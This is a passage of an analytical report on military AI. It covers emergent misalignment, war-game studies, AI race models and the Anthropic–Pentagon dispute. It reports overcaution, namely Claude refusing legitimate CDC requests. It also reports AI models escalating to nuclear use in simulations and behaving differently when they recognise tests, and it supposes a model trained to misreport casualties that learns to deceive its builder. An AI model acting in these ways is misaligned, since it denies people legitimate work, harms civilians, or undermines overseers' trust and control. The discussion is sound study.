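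No published study appears to have trained a model for lawful combat and then tested it for emergent misalignment. The controls in the insecure-code experiment give some reason to expect that such training would cause little misalignment outside combat, because the model did not become broadly misaligned when users in the training examples had openly asked for insecure code. Honest combat examples would likewise state their purpose, with a commander ordering an attack on enemy fighters and the model helping to plan it. They could also include unlawful orders that the model refuses.

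But the same reasoning suggests that a malicious developer could build a machine that massacres villagers on command and otherwise behaves normally. If he trains a model to obey orders to kill villagers, and the training examples state those orders openly, the result may resemble the models that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned.

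Training a model to deceive might be riskier for the builder. Suppose he teaches it to report dead farmers as dead soldiers when an officer asks for an honest count. This is close to the original experiment, because the model gives someone a harmful answer disguised as a proper one. It might then learn to deceive its builder too, but nobody has tested this either.

Lawful builders shouldn't rely too much on the comparison. It is still a hypothesis that implied intention causes emergent misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues cite cases that followed training on apparently harmless material, including aesthetic preferences. Betley and colleagues report another team's finding that the effect is stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. An army that wants a model without refusals might well start with a helpful-only one. But that team saw the effect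 only when at least 75 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, and an army could mix its combat examples with many more about maintenance and medicine.

The closest evidence from a real military model comes from EdgeRunner 20B, which FitzGerald and colleagues made by fine-tuning one of OpenAI's open-weight models on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They found no significant decline on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The insecure-code models had differed markedly from the controls on the same test. EdgeRunner's result is mildly reassuring, but the company was testing its own product, and the training data covered military knowledge more than violent behaviour. FitzGerald and colleagues also did not report asking the model the kinds of questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

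This research provides little evidence about a drone's targeting software, because the experiments all used language models, and a network that only labels objects in pictures can't give malicious advice.

### General models in simulated military command

Researchers also study control by putting a general model in command and seeing which methods it chooses. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in war games. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now old, and more recent experiments have not settled the question.

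In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with each model facing each rival six times and itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

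At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The share of each model's appearances in which it reached three levels was:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

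Each model appeared only 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so a single appearance changes a figure by about seven percentage points. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were both accidents in the simulation. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider tactical campaign in the other. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

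These models were given the role of a national leader in a crisis and, without disobeying anyone, used means that many real leaders would have rejected. This is what we would expect from Hinton's point about micromanagement. If a commander tells a system to win and lets it choose how, it may win by methods he would never have authorised.

Payne's results also show how a test can mislead a builder. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A builder who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

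Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got much less alarming answers by asking single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Every model chose to use them less than 2 per cent of the time.

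Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, which is only half of Payne's 95 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from facing an opponent who also escalates, from the deadlines, or from having a game to win.

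The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases, so an officer who asked once and got a moderate answer would have learned little about what the model would advise the next time. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

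Neither experiment reliably predicts conduct in war. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial, with fictional states and rules for winning. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options that left out steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers could probably reject its advice.

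Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model may behave more safely than it would in real use if it recognises a safety test, or may launch missiles because it recognises that it is playing a game and nobody will die.

### Why even a malicious builder wants control

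Even ruthless builders have as much reason as anyone to keep control of their machines, which is a good reply to the fear that they will lose it. A weapon that disobeys orders may kill its owner's troops, start a war he can't win or attack him. Ukraine keeps people in the decision to attack partly to protect its own soldiers, and a dictator would want his soldiers protected too. He would probably also welcome other people's research on control, since the methods would work for him as well. This creates a tradeoff, because research that reduces misalignment can also make misuse easier.

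A builder who wants to control his robots may still fail to. A militia may lack the engineers to test a planning system properly, and a state at war may feel pressure to deploy one before it finishes testing. Effectiveness and control can also conflict. If the enemy can imitate the command to stop, the builder will want his robots to ignore stop commands that seem false, and some of those will be real. Secret codes can help a robot recognize real commands, but only while its radio link works. Under heavy jamming, the builder may prefer a weapon he can't recall to one that never reaches its target.

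The builder's interest in control is also narrower than the public's. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target in ten of every 1,000 missions, killing villagers nine times and the builder's own troops once. A builder who cares only about his own side counts one error, which he can remove cheaply by programming the drone not to attack near his own lines. He then has no reason of his own to pay for better software to prevent the other nine.

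If a more capable system, such as a planning system, began gathering power for itself, it would endanger its builder along with everyone else. The builder would therefore have an interest in keeping it under his command, and measures that did so would also protect his enemies from a machine takeover.

But those measures would not protect the people the builder wants to kill. Better control makes the builder safer from his own weapon, but it also reduces the chance that his targets will survive because the weapon malfunctions or fails to follow orders.

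## How competition reduces spending on safety

A builder who wants to keep control of his machines needs time to test them, but may feel he can't spare it if a rival is about to finish first. Developers who want to protect everyone face the same pressure. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, which later researchers have extended and partly contradicted.

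### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

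Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader's choice of s then depends on what would tempt the other team:

1. The rival can win only by setting its own safety below s − D.
2. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e).
3. If the rival undercuts the leader by as little as possible, it wins with a safety level of almost s − D, which is also its expected value.
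4. Undercutting therefore pays only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can set its safety level as high as s = D/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the rival gains by cutting its own safety to win. If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The rival could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win. If e is 1, the leader's limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, although neither team wants a disaster.

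Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when chance decides the teams' capabilities. If each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
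| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Throughout this table, danger increases with the number of teams. The paper describes one exception, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others than against one.

In the model, danger is always lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. The paper's abstract also says that danger grows the more the teams know, but the rows with e = 0.5 show that this isn't always true. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races between states are usually less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart in capability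 compete less, though those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Keeping capabilities secret because of the 2013 result would therefore be rash.

### A rival who spends nothing on safety

The rivals in this model undercut the leader on safety only when doing so benefits them, but Hinton's bad actors might do it regardless. The analysis below extends the model to a rival that sets its safety to zero whatever the leader does, a case Armstrong and colleagues did not consider.

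The rival's score is now just its capability, so the leader must keep s at or below its lead, D, to stay in front. A lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, even if the two teams feel little enmity towards each other. With no lead, a team can't take any precautions without falling behind, and if the reckless team is ahead, a careful one can't win at all.

The careful team still has a reason to race, because its win would have a 20 per cent chance of going well and the reckless team's win would have none. Even a developer who cares only about safety could accept this argument, but every developer can make it about every rival, including rivals who are just as careful.

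A developer with a six-month lead, about how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier, could let safety precautions delay it by at most six months before rivals caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that those who abandon safety will win the race, and that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

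The model understates Hinton's problem in one respect. It counts a victory without an accident as a success for the winner, but a malicious developer who wins this way may use the system to massacre people.

In another respect, the model by Armstrong and colleagues overstates the problem, because it assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that finishing second is worth little. That may be true of superintelligence, but drones are still useful to an army that gets them six months after its enemy. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, so a race for drones should put less pressure on safety than a race for superintelligence. War adds pressure to shorten testing, though, because an army under attack loses soldiers while it tests.

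### What safety costs

The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some precautions improve the product, such as those that make a chatbot follow instructions or stop a drone from attacking its own side. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because reliable systems bring benefits and developers may be liable for harm.

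Other precautions, such as the training-data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, cost little. Anthropic's current safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills from making chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) says it introduced them at "reasonable costs" to the company.

Precautions are most burdensome when they take a long time or need outside help. Anthropic doubts that it could meet stricter standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers is not yet possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. There seems to be no good public estimate of how much safety work as a whole slows a leading developer.

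Competition therefore probably does the most to weaken precautions that protect people other than customers and commanders. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm that is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

### When rivals share the danger

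A machine takeover would threaten every developer, so even bitter rivals might slow down to avoid one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

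If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a firm would do better by slowing down, so racing is no longer stable, and the leader may pause until safety knowledge catches up or its rival does. At levels of danger in between, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because one can gain a larger lead before the other notices.

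Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar problem. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while their AI becomes able to outperform the best human scientists. A laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ measures how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. If the laboratories decided together, it would be only 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference arises because a laboratory can take the prize from the others by finishing early, although the group gains the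 same whoever wins. The rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

| | Computing spent on more capable AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of a common rule | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27 per cent of what a common rule would. More safety spending without a slower pace also helps only moderately. If all three laboratories raised the share of computing they devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, to lower the risk somewhat but not slow the race.

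These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the laboratories would choose to race at the assumed speed. With a starting figure of 25 per cent, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent. Recent models also explain more about speed than about how much developers choose to spend on safety. Gan holds the safety share fixed while the laboratories compete, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists a similar assumption among its limitations.

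Gan finds that if the laboratories each published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also read the findings, and so could a malicious developer.

A dictator who wanted superintelligence might hold back if he believed it could turn on him. He has no such reason to hold back robot soldiers of ordinary ability, because when they massacre villagers on his orders, only the villagers are harmed.

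### Safety research that makes developers bolder

If competition leaves too little money for safety, funding more research and giving the results to everyone could fail to fix the problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how, using a model of two states that choose whether to deploy a military technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys also chooses how powerful a version to use, and more powerful versions are more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

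Suppose a state can deploy a large drone swarm with a 20 per cent risk of starting an unintended war, or a smaller one with a 5 per cent risk. It considers 20 per cent too dangerous and deploys the smaller swarm. Researchers then reduce the large swarm's risk to 15 per cent, which the state accepts, so it deploys the large swarm instead. The safety improvement has led the state to raise the risk of war from 5 to 15 per cent.

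This effect, known as risk compensation, has limits. Once a state is using the most powerful version, making that version safer lowers the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter enemies need less encouragement to deploy dangerous technology. If Hinton's malicious developer used better safety techniques, he might well be less likely to cause an accident.

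The laboratories in Gan's model also respond to better safety research by going faster, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because they do speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tried, the extra speed cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain, so the research would still be worth paying for.

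### Falling behind, or believing it

In the 2013 model, a larger lead always makes the two-team race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that this can be wrong when enmity is high, because a capable state that is slightly behind may gamble on a dangerous version of the technology. The risk then falls if that state catches up. A state that is far behind is more likely to wait, because it has little chance of winning even if it gambles. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

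There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

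The researchers had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers explored the data further, they found that players tended to choose unsafe development when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. This is weak support for the idea of a dangerous laggard, because the researchers had not set out to test that idea and the players endangered only their own winnings.

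Developers may also misjudge how far ahead or behind they are. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that an actor who overestimates a rival may invest too much in capability. In the two-team model with e at 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 but believes the lead is only 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

If a rival spends nothing on safety, it is worse for the leader to overestimate its lead than to underestimate it. A leader that has a lead of 0.2, believes it is 0.3, and spends 0.3 on precautions will lose to the reckless rival, and disaster is then certain. A leader that is unsure of its lead therefore has a reason to spend less than all of it on safety.

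Fear of a rival can also persist after the rival is defeated. Stafford and colleagues recount that in 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. The calculation behind the worry was flawed, but some concern remained until the first test. The United States went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany never came close to building one and had surrendered two months before the test.

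### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer changing its safety commitments because of competitors. In 2023 the company adopted a voluntary policy that tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In terms of the race model, Anthropic promised to keep s at or above a minimum, regardless of its lead.

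Anthropic dropped a unilateral safety promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

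Anthropic also gave reasons other than competition. It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had also hoped governments would help with the strictest safeguards, but they had moved slowly.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, one of which closely matches the case of the reckless rival. If it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead, so the lead limits the delay. It will also delay to match its competitors' precautions if all those close to building such a model have strong precautions. It promises no delay if it has no clear lead and even one of those competitors is careless.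 Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. It gave up the commitment because it feared one would. Its explanation is plausible, but a company that would rather not pause could also use competition as a convenient excuse.

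Gan's model gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that one company pausing by itself could make the world less safe. When one of the model's three laboratories slows down, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, and the other two slow down a little too. But all three laboratories in the model are equally careful. Anthropic's argument is stronger if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and strongest if one of those overtaking it is a malicious developer.

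On 18 November 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, as well as both people who want faster AI development and people who want it slower. The organisers cited the dropped commitment and accused Anthropic of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York.

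The statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves, could escape human control, "yet races to build it first" (quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper. It began trading on the stock market the next day, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its filing for investors had described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next. The filing is good evidence for the critics because it presents as an advantage what Anthropic elsewhere calls a danger.

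The dispute depends largely on what Anthropic does with a lead. In the race model, a leader gives up as much of its lead for safety as it can without losing. A real company can also use its lead to get further ahead. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". That may be true, but being first helps only if the company eventually gives up some of its lead for safety.

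### Developers who have slowed down

Some developers have accepted delays despite competition from rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of his own, which includes delaying the company's Mythos model and filtering requests about biology very aggressively. Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks Anthropic had to make some of them for other reasons.

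OpenAI told the Associated Press in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Experts told the AP that calls for caution might also help Anthropic and OpenAI politically and attract investors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that month. He says in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) that the companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

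These cases are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which a developer with a close rival cannot take any precautions. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay that let a rival overtake it. A pause does little harm to a company's competitive position if the pause is short or the rival is pausing too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that all developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He published the essay seven months after his company dropped its promise to pause alone. The two positions are consistent, since a company can refuse to stop by itself and still prefer that all companies stop. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, although Musk thought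 that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public.

Holding back a product in this way would do little to slow a race between armies, because armies can use a weapon without releasing it to the public. Amodei's rivals at least say they share his fear of losing control of AI. An army deciding whether to spend another six months teaching its drones to recognise civilians has no such assurance from its enemy, which may welcome the delay.

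## What happens when a developer refuses to supply weapons

A developer that can't slow an arms race by itself can still refuse to supply it. Anthropic partly refused in February 2026, the same week it dropped its promise to pause development. The US government retaliated by trying to cut it off from federal business. Court records make this the best-documented case of what a refusal achieves.

### From contract terms to a blacklist

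The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Neither side disputes most of the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

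Anthropic had no objection to military work in general. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that his company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The dispute over the two remaining limits went through six steps:

1. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court filing by Anthropic that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept these two.
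2. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
3. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
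4. On 26 February Amodei refused in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
5. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
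6. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two procurement laws. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over one law and in Washington, D.C., over the other.

Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one presented Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Negotiations also continued after the designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

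### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet be trusted to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake might kill the wrong people. He presented the limit as based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, which is different from trying to control military decisions.

Research on simulated command gives him some support. The language models that Jensen and colleagues tested often answered the same question about escalation differently when asked again. Such an inconsistent model is a poor choice for deciding whom to kill, although the experiment did not test target selection.

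The reliability argument will no longer apply if models improve enough. If a future Claude could tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse. Its argument about surveillance is more durable. Anthropic thinks AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much.

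Anthropic also had moral reasons. It said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and in January Amodei had published an essay calling for firm limits on what democracies do with AI. Pentagon officials therefore had reason to suspect that better test results alone would not change his mind.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, because they are elected and can be removed for misusing the army, while a software supplier is unelected. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology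 keeping control over lawful military uses.

This argument works even if Anthropic's values are excellent. A supplier that can forbid autonomous weapons this year could forbid help to an unpopular ally next year, after the army has built its plans around the supplier's product. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

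The Pentagon's second argument is that built-in restrictions make a model unreliable in action. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency with legitimate reasons to ask about disease. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a trained refusal can block legitimate work, but it is weak evidence about the military model because the agency was using the commercial model, which has more safeguards.

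Michael's original memorandum went much further, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon's lawyers then argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. Every supplier's models carry that risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

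The Pentagon also said it did not want to do the things Anthropic prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That wording would allow more than Anthropic's limit, because a person who launches a drone and lets it choose its victims is still involved. US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Still, the dispute was mainly over who had the right to rule the uses out.

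### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", which her injunction left it free to do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the designation under the other law. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a war than to one company's financial losses.

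The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
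| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Practical effect | Ends the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions. The majority thought the question under the broader law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

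Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds his example of a critical defence system that might "fail to engage". At the hearing in May, he had worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic also thinks Claude is too unpredictable for some military work, but it concludes that nobody should let Claude choose targets yet, whereas Katsas concludes that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

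Henderson replied that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not think it covered an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

The courts disagreed more directly about the government's motives. The D.C. Circuit stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused the contract term (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Lin stressed that officials attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in the announcements, and that the designation came days after the dispute over the company's limits became public. Both may be partly right. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted another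 supplier, and the publicity why the punishment extended to agencies and contractors with no part in national security.

Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts, but the rest of the government can use it.

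### When one supplier refuses and others sign

The main objection to refusing is that a determined customer will buy from someone else. If four rival suppliers decided independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. A single refusal is therefore less likely to prevent a sale when there are more suppliers.

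Real suppliers don't decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A customer can also try to frighten other suppliers by punishing the first one that refuses, which Lin believed the government was doing.

The Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic before the dispute began. Microsoft and Google were among four companies that won a joint contract for military cloud computing in December 2022. In June 2025, OpenAI received an agreement of the same size as Anthropic's, and Google and Elon Musk's xAI received theirs in July. That December, the Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform to staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. These agreements explain why Hegseth could threaten to do without Anthropic, but they don't show that the other companies stepped in because it refused.

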